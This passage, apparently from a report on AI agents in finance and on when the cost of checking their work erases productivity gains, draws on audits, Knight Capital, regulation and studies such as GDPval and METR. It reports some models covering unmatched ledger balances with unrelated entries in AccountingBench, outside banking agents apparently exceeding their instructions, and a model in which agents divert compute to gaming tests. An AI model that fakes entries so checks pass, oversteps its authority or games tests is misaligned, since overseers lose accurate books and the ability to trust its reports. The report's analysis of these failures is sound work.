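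The best time to catch a false policy is before the customer reads it. A program could require the agent to attach the policy passage that supports its answer, and a second model could judge whether it does. These checks could have caught the errors at Air Canada, where the page the chatbot linked to contradicted its answer, and at Cursor, where the agent would have had no passage to attach.

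## Where does finance let agents act, and where does it require a check?

Finance had ways of setting error tolerance long before AI agents. Accountants decide how much error a company's accounts can contain before it matters, then check enough to be reasonably sure that the actual amount is lower. Finance also has decades of experience with trading software that acts too fast for anyone to approve each order.

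### How much error auditors accept

An error in a company's accounts is material if it could reasonably change a decision by someone who relies on them, such as a lender or investor. Auditors set a dollar threshold for this, often starting from 5% of annual profit before tax. For a wholesaler with $2 million in pre-tax profit, that is $100,000. Errors in several accounts can add up, so the auditor also sets a lower limit for each account, called the tolerable misstatement. For the wholesaler's supplier invoices, it might be $50,000.

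The amount isn't the only test. A $10,000 error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit or hides a bribe.

Materiality protects the people who read the accounts, so it also differs from the error tolerance a company needs for an agent. If the agent pays a fraudster $40,000 and the wholesaler records the loss correctly, the accounts are accurate, but the wholesaler has still lost the money.

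### The audit risk model

Auditors estimate how likely they are to approve accounts that contain a material error:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error would arise if the company had no checks. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss such an error. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests also miss it, which is one minus the tests' detection rate.

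Suppose the auditor of the wholesaler's invoices puts inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%, and will accept an audit risk of 5%. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%.

That figure determines how much the auditor has to test. If the invoices total $5 million, the tolerable misstatement of $50,000 is 1% of the total. The auditor can pick dollars at random and examine the invoice each one belongs to, which makes large invoices more likely to be examined. If 1% of the dollars are wrong, an auditor who picks 207 has just under a 12.5% chance of missing all the wrong ones.

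Suppose an agent enters the invoices and takes over the checks staff used to do. If the auditor doesn't rely on those checks at all, control risk rises to 100%, detection risk has to fall to 6.25%, and the auditor needs 276 picks. The wholesaler saves staff time but pays for a third more audit testing. The audit also comes after the agent has paid the invoices, so the wholesaler can correct its accounts but may not recover the money.

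The percentages are usually judgements, and many auditors rate each risk only as low, medium or high. If the company tested its checks on people's mistakes, the resulting figure for control risk may be far too low for an agent's errors.

### Separation of duties and reconciliation

Separation of duties and reconciliation are two of the oldest checks in accounting. Under separation of duties, the employee who enters a payment can't also approve it, so a second person sees each entry and stealing money takes two people.

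Companies can easily lose this protection when they introduce agents. If one copy of a model enters an invoice and another copy approves it, both may misread the same smudged figure, even though they have separate logins. A clerk could also use an agent to approve the clerk's own entries. IMDA recommends that users shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have, which would prevent this. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to an accountable person, user or department, so that the records show who did what.

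Reconciliation, such as comparing the ledger with the bank statement, works well because the bank keeps its record independently. It stops working if the agent can add entries to the ledger until the two agree.

### AccountingBench

Language models did this in AccountingBench, a 2025 test by Penrose, a team of AI researchers in New York. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* describes it as a test of whether popular models could close the books for a real business. Closing the books means recording a month's transactions, sorting them into categories and checking that the balances agree with outside records.

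The models worked through a year of the company's data month by month, using tools to search records, run code and post entries. Penrose compared their balances with a human accountant's. Nobody corrected the books between months, so a mistake in January was still there in December.

The best models, Claude 4 and Grok 4, were more than 95% accurate in the early months but below 85% by the end of the year. Several others stopped partway through. When the ledger didn't match the bank records, some models covered the difference with unrelated transactions.

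Suppose the online shop's ledger shows $800 more cash than its bank statement because the agent forgot to record a payment to a supplier. If the agent then enters a fictitious $800 advertising payment, the totals match. The shop now has a false expense, its accounts still show a debt to the supplier, and the reconciliation that should have exposed the first error no longer reveals either one.

The shop could prevent this by letting the agent propose adjustments but not post them. A program could also reject any entry that doesn't point to a bill or a line on the bank statement, and send unexplained differences to a clerk.

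An accountant who corrected the books every month would stop errors from carrying over into the next. But even books that are 95% accurate for the month could contain a material error, so the accountant would have to check more than the totals.

Those models date from 2025, and newer ones are better at most things, but accounting still seems hard for them. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports a test with 160 tasks at ten simulated companies. On a typical attempt, Claude Fable 5 met 56.4% of the criteria set by experts, ahead of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at 52.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 51.5%. Mercor considers it more important that no model succeeded consistently. A company that runs the same payroll every month needs a model that is right every time, and an average score can hide occasional failures.

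The two tests use different tasks and scoring, so comparing their results doesn't show how much models have improved. A missed criterion might reflect a badly labelled column rather than a wrong payment.

PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation* reports that in another test, FinBalance, there were large gaps between the balance sheets that models produced and those obtained by replaying the models' own entries. As a simple check, a company can let the agent suggest entries and have ordinary accounting software, which adds them up correctly, produce the balance sheet. This removes the arithmetic errors, but an expense could still be in the wrong category.

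### What people still sign at banks and insurers

Bank of Singapore, OCBC's private bank, uses agents to prepare material for a decision that people make. Before accepting a wealthy client, a bank has to establish where the client's money came from, partly to avoid helping to launder money. In IMDA's case study, agents read tax filings, company reports, property documents and dividend statements, then draft a memo on the client's source of wealth using the bank's guidelines and benchmarks.

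The agents start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and each has a narrow task such as extracting figures, drafting or checking. People review the results after the agents assess the documents, and designated reviewers give final approval. The system makes no decisions about credit, risk or whether to accept the client.

The early review seems especially useful. If an agent misreads a salary of $90,000 as $900,000, a person can correct it before the rest of the memo depends on it. Later the mistake would be harder to spot, because the memo would read well and its conclusions would fit the wrong figure. The client also has little reason to report an error that makes their wealth look easier to explain. The case study says the aims are more consistent analysis and less manual work, but it doesn't report how many errors the reviewers catch.

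Some insurance work has much lower stakes. In 2025, Allianz introduced Project Nemo in Australia, where seven agents process claims of up to A$500 for food spoiled during a power cut. They check the policy and the weather and look for signs of fraud, but an employee still makes the final decision on the payout.

That may be stricter than the break-even rule requires. With the error rate and checking cost used earlier for the shop's invoices, a check is worthwhile only when a missed error costs more than $260, and many claims for spoiled food must be smaller than that. But the employee also protects customers whose valid claims the agents would refuse. An insurer could reasonably let agents pay the smallest claims without a check and have a person review every refusal.

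### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

An employee at a bank or an insurer usually has time to read a file before deciding, but a trading firm's software may send thousands of orders to a stock exchange before anyone can read one.

Knight Capital was an American firm that traded shares for its customers. Its software contained an old function that nobody was supposed to use, and a code change in 2005 had left that function defective. In late July 2012, Knight incorrectly installed new code on the system that sent its orders to the market. According to the SEC (2013), the US securities regulator, certain orders then triggered the defective function, and the system kept sending more orders because it could no longer detect when an order had been filled.

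On 1 August, Knight's system sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. By the time Knight stopped it, the firm had a net position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of 74 others that it didn't own, according to the SEC's order, as quoted by Courthouse News. Knight lost more than $460 million.

The system was sending about 1,500 orders a second, too many for employees to approve each one. At five seconds per order, one employee would need about two hours to review a single second of trading.

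Monitoring didn't help much either. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the faulty system and identified an error. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Knight also had a tool for monitoring its financial risk, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that the tool wasn't connected to order entry. Trading therefore continued past the firm's capital limits while technical staff looked for the fault.

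### Limits in place of approval

The SEC's 2010 market access rule was already meant to prevent this kind of accident. It requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to the market, including by checking orders before they get there. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case brought under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings.

The SEC describes two automatic checks that Knight lacked. The first would have compared the orders leaving the system with the orders coming in. A program could have detected that 212 orders had become thousands and stopped, even without any information about the faulty code. The second would have blocked orders once the firm's total exposure exceeded a set amount. If Knight had stopped at $100 million of unwanted positions instead of about $6.65 billion, and its loss had shrunk in proportion, it would have lost about $7 million.

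A total limit like this is useful for AI agents because nobody has to predict the mistake. It works whether software repeats one fault, as Knight's did, or makes a different mistake each time, as an agent might. But it won't catch a bad trade that stays below the limit, and stopping suddenly can leave a firm with half-finished trades that someone has to sort out.

The rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify each year that its controls comply, so a person signs off on the limits in advance rather than on each order. That certification provides little assurance if the company has tested the wrong things. According to the SEC, Knight's reviews mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. A company that uses agents could make the same mistake by testing whether its spending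 cap works but not whether the agent can reach an account that has no cap.

### Payments that are final

Payments don't move as fast as Knight's orders, but some are just as hard to take back. How the shop pays determines its undo window, and so how much it can let an agent do alone:

| How the shop pays | If the agent makes a mistake | What the agent might do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Card | The shop can dispute some charges, often for about 120 days | Buy supplies up to the card's limit |
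| ACH, the network for ordinary US bank payments | The shop can try to reverse a duplicate, a wrong amount or a payment to the wrong recipient within five banking days | Pay known suppliers, if someone reconciles the account daily |
| Wire or instant transfer | The payment is final, and the shop has to ask the recipient to return it | Prepare the payment for a person to approve |
| Cryptocurrency | The payment is final, and the shop may not know who received it | Prepare the payment for a person to approve |

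Because of the five-day limit, if the shop compares its ledger with its bank statement only once a month, it will find most ACH mistakes too late to reverse them. A daily comparison leaves several days to act, although a reversal may still fail if the recipient has already spent the money.

The earlier figures for a $5,000 invoice show how much it matters whether a payment can be reversed. If the shop recovers 97% of mistaken card payments at $10 each, a missed error costs about $160 on average, too little to justify the clerk's $4 check. If it recovers only 20% of mistaken wires, a missed error costs about $4,000, and each check saves about $64.

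A recovery rate of 97% is optimistic because card disputes cover less than people often assume. A buyer can usually dispute a charge for goods that never arrived. But if the agent orders 500 kettles instead of 50 and an honest seller delivers them, the shop has to rely on the seller's returns policy.

A final payment is less dangerous when the shop can recover the money or has capped the possible loss. An agent can use instant transfers between the shop's own accounts because the shop can send the money back. The shop could also give the agent a separate account containing $2,000, with no overdraft or automatic top-up. Even if every payment from that account were final, the agent couldn't lose more than $2,000 before someone added more.

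### Agents that banks don't control

A bank can set such limits for its own agents, but some customers now give outside agents their banking passwords. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase moved to block outside agents from operating customers' accounts directly. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank wouldn't admit just any outside agent, because unrestricted access would put customers and the bank at risk (Faridi, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*). Other large banks have also imposed restrictions (Abdullahi, 2026, *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns*).

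It isn't clear how often outside agents have caused harm. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) cites an Axios report that some agents had reached customers' accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions, but Reuters couldn't immediately confirm it.

The banks' concern is reasonable even if there have been few incidents. An agent that logs in with a customer's password can generally do whatever the customer can, and the bank may not be able to tell them apart. A customer who shares a password can't restrict the agent to reading balances. But banks also have a commercial reason to keep other companies' products away from their customers, so a complete ban isn't necessarily the safest arrangement that would still be useful. A separate login that let an agent only read balances, or pay a few approved recipients up to a daily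 cap, would deal with much of the risk.

IMDA is similarly cautious about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people use as a personal assistant. It advises organisations not to use unmodified OpenClaw in systems that handle financial transactions.

### What US supervisors expect

For 15 years, American banks managed the risks of their statistical models under guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it in April. The Federal Reserve issued the revision jointly with two other banking regulators, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

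The new guidance covers how banks should develop, validate and monitor models, but it leaves out generative and agentic AI. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes these as "novel and rapidly evolving" and says the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use them. The guidance also leaves out simple software that follows fixed rules, such as a basic payment script. However, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that agents remain subject to the general expectations for risk management and governance at banks.

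In November 2026, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for evaluating agents. The framework covers all AI, which it calls "super intelligence" following a presidential order. Its main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure increase. The OCC suggests classifying systems by those consequences, by how much authority the bank gives them and by how closely people supervise them, rather than by how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

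This is consistent with the case for separating capability from autonomy, and it gives supervisors a reason to look at an agent's access before its test scores.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists reversibility, financial impact and the scope of an agent's permissions among the factors a bank may consider. The framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from one "on the loop", who monitors the agent and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Knight's staff wouldn't have counted as "on the loop" for most of those 45 minutes, because they were trying to find the fault while the orders continued. The framework also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

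The framework creates no new requirements for banks, and much of it describes what a bank "may" do. Examiners will therefore have to use their judgement, and they could give different advice to two banks with similar agents.

State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and their umbrella group has published its own questions and risk tiers for examiners inspecting AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). By June, regulators had already begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations, PYMNTS reported in *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

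### The UK and Singapore

British supervisors mostly apply existing rules to AI. The Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. These banks must keep a list of their models, rank them by risk and have them validated by people who didn't build them. The principles can cover AI models, but they weren't designed for agents that take actions. The Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it didn't plan to write special rules for AI. It relies partly on a regime that makes senior managers personally accountable for their areas, so a bank can't blame an agent for a decision a manager allowed it to make.

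Singapore has gone further, with guidance that explicitly includes agents. In October 2026, its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines for all financial institutions and all types of AI. Institutions should assign clear responsibility for AI risks, manage those risks throughout a system's life and adjust their controls to the level of risk, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). They also remain accountable for AI from other companies, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). A bank that buys an agent therefore has to learn enough about it to manage its failures.

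Institutions have until October 2027 to meet the oversight requirements and until October 2028 to meet the controls on a system's life cycle, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Monetary Authority of Singapore published AI risk management operationalisation handbook*.

Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* describes a white paper, developed under an MAS initiative, that proposes a framework for how an institution authorises an agent's actions, when a person steps in and what the system records at each decision. This addresses the practical problem more directly than a general instruction to supervise agents, because someone has to turn "high risk" into a rule that software can enforce, such as stopping every transfer to a new recipient.

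*MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance it needs for agents. Banks that let agents make payments before then will largely have to choose their own thresholds.

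## When do verification costs erase the productivity gain?

A company that carefully checks an agent's work can spend longer on a task than it did before it had the agent. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, give a simple formula for when this happens. GDPval is OpenAI's test of how well AI models do professional work from 44 occupations.

In the formula, a person gives a task to a model once and reviews the result. If it isn't good enough, the person does the task by hand. Let H be the time the task takes by hand, M the time the model takes, R the time the review takes, and w the share of results the reviewer accepts. The average time is

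time with AI = M + R + (1 − w) × H

By hand the task would take H, so the model saves time only if

M + R < w × H

Suppose the online shop's analyst takes 400 minutes to write a quarterly sales report, and 110 minutes to review one that an agent wrote almost instantly. The shop breaks even if the analyst accepts 27.5% of the agent's reports and writes the rest from scratch. At a 50% acceptance rate, a report takes the analyst 310 minutes on average, which saves 90 minutes, or less than a quarter of the original time.

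Unlike the break-even rule, this formula compares a checked agent with having no agent at all.

### GDPval's own figures

On the 220 tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues analysed, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. They set w to the share of attempts that experts preferred to another expert's work on the same task.

| Model | Share accepted | Speed with no review | Speed with one try | Speed with repeated tries |
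|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

An expert who tried GPT-4o once on each task would have spent about an hour longer per task than an expert working alone. With GPT-5, the expert would have saved about 45 minutes per task.

In the last column, the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, which takes (M + R) ÷ w on average. If the first attempt saves time, so does every later one, as long as the chance of success stays the same. Patwardhan and colleagues think that chance would rise because the expert would improve the instructions. But a task that a model has already failed is probably harder than average, which would lower the chance of success.

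These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would presumably win more often. But even if experts accepted every attempt, the 109-minute review would keep the speed-up below fourfold. As models improve, review takes up a growing share of the remaining time.

The result also depends on what counts as acceptable. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 attempts that had lost to the expert's version, they rated only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. Most of the rest were usable. A company that needed only usable work would reject about 18% of GPT-5's attempts instead of 61%, and it would finish tasks more than twice as fast as by hand.

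Other simplifications make the model look better than it would in an office. GDPval's tasks come with complete instructions, which someone in a company would have to write. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to less than half their length.

### Errors that the review misses

A reviewer who overlooks errors increases the saving the formula gives, because they accept more work. If half of the agent's sales reports are good and the analyst catches every bad one, the shop saves 90 minutes per report. If the analyst catches only 60% of the bad ones, the share accepted rises to 70% and the apparent saving to 170 minutes. But one report in five is now wrong, and the manager relies on it.

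To include these errors, let u be the share of tasks that end with a missed error and L the time each one costs:

net time saved = w × H − M − R − u × L

If a bad report costs more than 400 minutes, the shop would do better with the careful analyst, despite the smaller apparent saving. If it costs more than 850 minutes, the shop would do better without the agent. (The analyst's own reports contain errors too, so only the additional ones should count.)

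Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which they define as work that would be harmful or dangerously wrong if used. Experts put about 3% of GPT-5's losing attempts in this category, or nearly 2% of all its attempts. Trying GPT-5 once saved about $55 on a $361 task. If reviewers missed half of the catastrophic attempts, the saving would disappear once each missed attempt cost about $6,000, and a wrong medical diagnosis could easily cost more.

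Any of the following changes would turn the shop's 90-minute saving into a loss:

| Change | Average result per report |
|---|---|
| None | 90 minutes saved |
| Review is nearly as hard as the task and takes 300 minutes | 100 minutes lost |
| The analyst accepts only 20% of reports | 30 minutes lost |
| Only a senior manager can review, and a minute of the manager's time is worth two of the analyst's | 20 minutes lost |
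| 2% of reports contain a missed error that costs 5,000 minutes, or about two weeks' work | 10 minutes lost |

Better models mainly help when reviewers reject many of the agent's reports. They do less to make review easier, because a reviewer may have to repeat most of the analysis to find out whether a good-looking report is right. They can also worsen a shortage of reviewers, because the agent produces more reports while a reviewer working 40 hours a week can still check only about 21.

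### METR's trials

METR measured AI's effect on real programming work in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial. Sixteen programmers listed tasks in open-source projects they already worked on, and a virtual coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each of the 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor with Anthropic's models of the time.

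The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. A company that relies on its staff's impressions could therefore believe it is saving time when it is losing time.

Checking explains part of the slowdown. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. That is about 11 minutes on a task that would take 119 minutes with AI and 100 without it. Even without those 11 minutes, the programmers would have been slower with AI. They also spent time writing prompts and waiting for answers, many of which they discarded.

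The trial's setting was hard for AI. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, so they were already fast, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The projects also had strict standards, and the measured times included making any changes that reviewers asked for.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten programmers who returned from the first trial and 4% less for the new recruits. Both results are compatible with no effect, since the plausible range runs from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits.

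The true savings are probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made people less willing to risk having to work without AI. METR considers the data very weak evidence of how much AI speeds people up.

Other methods give higher numbers but have their own problems. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work as of March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates. In another study, METR (2026) had a language model read records of seven staff members' coding sessions and estimate how long the work would have taken by hand. This suggested time savings of 1.5 to 13 times, which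 METR treats as a soft upper bound. One reason such estimates run high, according to the research group Epoch AI, is that they count time saved on code people wouldn't have thought worth writing by hand.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2.

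AI may not have caused all of this increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose use hadn't changed, which gave an increase of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, so AI's total effect could be anywhere between 1.5 and 2.1 times. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the developers chose when and how much to use AI.

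The company didn't seem to be gaming its target. Pull requests got larger, and longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

Reviewers couldn't keep up, as the whole company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became less detailed. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

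By those figures, reviewers commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, mainly because there were more reviewers. If the company had required written comments on 39% of pull requests, the same effort would have covered only about 1.7 times the original volume. The company got the rest of its growth by accepting less human review.

That may have been a good decision. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change didn't rise, and developers weren't more likely to submit a fix after AI-written code than to submit a new feature. But these measures miss security flaws, outages and hard-to-maintain code, and some of those problems take more than a few months to appear. He and his colleagues conclude only that quality didn't drop suddenly.

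### More code, fewer extra releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined whether extra code becomes finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier.

With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits (recorded changes to the code) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases.

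Demirer and colleagues explain this with a weak-link model. Each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing a pull request or preparing a launch, and neither can easily replace the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code is useless without a matching increase in human effort. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, this gives

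output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1, tripling the code alone raises output by 24%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. In practice, developers who write less code by hand can spend more time on review, which would raise that limit.

Releases are an imperfect measure, because a single release can contain one new feature or ten. But the app stores show a similar pattern. New apps have become more common since mid-2025, but total use of new apps did not rise in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. The apps may be worse, or people may have no time for more of them, in which case faster review wouldn't help.

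### Why the studies disagree

These results conflict less than they appear to, because METR measured the time to finish a task, He and colleagues counted pull requests, and Demirer and colleagues followed the work to its release. A developer could easily write twice as much code, submit 50% more pull requests and release only slightly more software.

The amount of review also differed. The projects in METR's first trial kept their standards, so the programmers had to work on the code until it met them. The company that He and colleagues studied let human review shrink, so review limited its output much less. A company that kept the METR projects' standards would probably see a smaller gain.

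Timing and the type of code explain some of the rest. In the study by He and colleagues, output rose by only about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept growing with use, so a short trial could miss most of the gain. The gain was also about 12% in code from before 2022, and could have been due to chance, compared with 44% in newer code. METR's first trial used old, large projects and early-2025 models. Simpler tools had already helped in other settings. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials at three companies and found that developers with autocomplete finished 26% more tasks, though the estimate was imprecise.

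It is less clear who benefits most. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study in which less experienced programmers used AI more but experienced ones got the productivity gains. That would make sense if experienced programmers check code faster. But He and colleagues found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers, perhaps because the company they studied had moved much of the checking to AI.

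### Outside software

There is much less evidence about agents in other kinds of work. In the studies that Demirer and colleagues review, AI tools mostly raised productivity by 15% to 50% in fields such as customer support, law, consulting and writing. Most of those studies tested early chatbots or autocomplete, and they measured how fast people did particular tasks. They don't show how much work a company finished after someone had checked it.

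GDPval covers more occupations, but it measures performance on a test rather than in a workplace. Models did best on tasks that take an expert under two hours and did worse as tasks got longer. This limits the savings, because the longest tasks would otherwise leave the most time for review.

Publishing shows what can happen when hardly anyone checks. Demirer and colleagues cite a study by Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell. Writers saved time, but readers spent longer finding a good book. A company that counted only its own hours would miss this kind of extra work for its customers.

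Reviewers also need to know the subject. O'Reilly describes a Harvard Business School study of 78 people who used AI for work outside their expertise. They came up with ideas as well as experts did, but those furthest from their own field did 13% worse at carrying them out. A company that uses agents in place of specialists may also lose the people who could have checked the agents' work.

### Why companies might deploy agents unchecked

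If checking uses up most of the gain, a company will be tempted to skip it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu, argues that this temptation will grow. Their model has two costs for each task:

cost to automate = difficulty ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience

Doubling computing power halves the cost of automating a task but leaves the cost of verifying the result unchanged. A programmer learns about some errors within milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn whether an investment was good. The expert who reviews the work remains responsible for it throughout that time, so the wait counts as a cost even if the review takes an hour.

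A company automates a task when an agent costs less than a person, but it can afford to check the agent's work only if checking costs less than the company is willing to spend on safety. As computing gets cheaper, more tasks become worth automating but remain too expensive to check. Catalini, Hui and Wu call these tasks the "Runaway Risk Zone".

They also expect reviewers to become scarcer. People learn to judge work by doing it, so if agents take over junior employees' tasks, fewer of them will become experts. The best experts' wages may also rise faster than their speed at checking, so each review would cost more even though it takes less time.

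All of this can lead to too little checking because companies often don't pay for all the harm they cause, as with the airline's misinformed customers. Companies also learn from each other's safety work, so each has a reason to let others pay for it. Catalini, Hui and Wu therefore expect more checking where liability is strict, as in health care and finance, and recommend insurance and liability rules that make companies bear more of the risk.

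The argument about who bears the loss is convincing. The claim that verification will stay expensive is weaker, because it is partly true by definition. Once software can do a check, such as an automatic test of code, that check becomes execution rather than verification under the model's definitions. Verification then includes only the checks that still need people.

### Can automatic checks keep up?

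The software company's experience suggests that checking can grow with computing power, at least in programming. Within months, AI was reviewing 84% of its pull requests, and the available measures of quality held steady. But the 84% figure doesn't measure how many errors the AI caught.

Outside programming, Patwardhan and colleagues built an automatic grader that compares two pieces of professional work. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as experts agreed with each other (71%), and it is much cheaper than an expert. But the experts often disagreed about which piece was better, so the result shows that quality is hard to judge more than it shows that a program can judge it reliably.

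An imperfect automatic check can still save a lot of time if it comes before the human review instead of replacing it. Suppose a program rejects 60% of the agent's bad sales reports and none of the good ones, and the agent rewrites each rejected report until one passes. The share of good reports reaching the analyst then rises from 50% to 71%. If the analyst still spots every bad one, the average saving rises from 90 minutes to about 176, and no more errors get through.

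Removing the analyst as well would save almost the full 400 minutes, but 29% of the reports would be wrong. Catalini, Hui and Wu warn that a checker with the same blind spots as the agent can give a company false confidence. Their model includes a large penalty for shared errors, but they assume its size rather than estimate it.

### Would more checking always help?

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, November 2026), by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, shows that society doesn't necessarily benefit when companies spend more on verification. In the paper's model, companies give computing capacity to agents that may divert some of it to unauthorised work, such as gaming a performance test. The more the agents divert, the greater the risk of a loss that hits every company.

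Owners can pay for verification that makes diversion less attractive to the agent. If only one company does this, its agent does more useful work. If all companies do it, they want more employees to work alongside their agents, which raises wages. The agents' useful work then brings in less profit, so the agents have less incentive to do it, which cancels part of the benefit. So if AI capacity stays the same, spending more on verification may leave people no better off.

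Pinter also finds that a small, coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can make people better off, because it lowers diversion and the shared risk without reducing useful production. A company in the model has little reason to do this alone, since it bears the cost while every company benefits.

The two models conflict less than they seem to. In both, companies ignore some of the harm they do to others. But in Pinter's model, verification discourages agents from pursuing the wrong goal, and an honest attempt that fails doesn't count as diversion. The model therefore has little bearing on a clerk's work checking invoices for misread dates, where the wage effect would probably be tiny. It is also a theory, and Pinter took its illustrative numbers from AI models' estimates, not companies' records. To find out whether companies check too little, someone would have to measure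 the losses from unchecked work, including those that fall on customers and other companies.

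## How much evidence justifies removing a check?

Checking uses up so much of the time an agent saves that a company will want to stop once it can show that the agent rarely errs. A good average score doesn't show this. Suppose two agents each get 2% of the online shop's invoices wrong. One fails only on invoices from a particular supplier, and on all of them, so the shop can send those to a clerk and stop checking the rest. The other fails at random, so the shop can't tell which invoices need a clerk. An average also counts a misspelt name and a payment to a fraudster as one error each. In VentureBeat's August survey, most of the firms that test their agents had seen one pass its tests and then fail in front of customers.

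### Four parts of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. They divide reliability into four dimensions and measure them with twelve metrics, including these:

| Dimension | Question | One metric |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result each time? | (2s − 1)², where s is the share of repeated runs that succeed, averaged over tasks |
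| Robustness | Does it cope with small changes? | Success rate on reworded instructions ÷ success rate on the originals, up to 1 |
| Predictability | Can anyone tell when it will fail? | How often the agent is more confident about a success than about a failure, across all such pairs |
| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | Share of tasks in which it breaks no rule, such as refunding the correct amount |

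An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1 for consistency, and one that succeeds in four scores 0.36. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, so the metric means little without the success rate.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent serves airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. They dropped the remaining 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. They ran each agent on each task five times, and also tried reworded instructions, broken tools and different data formats.

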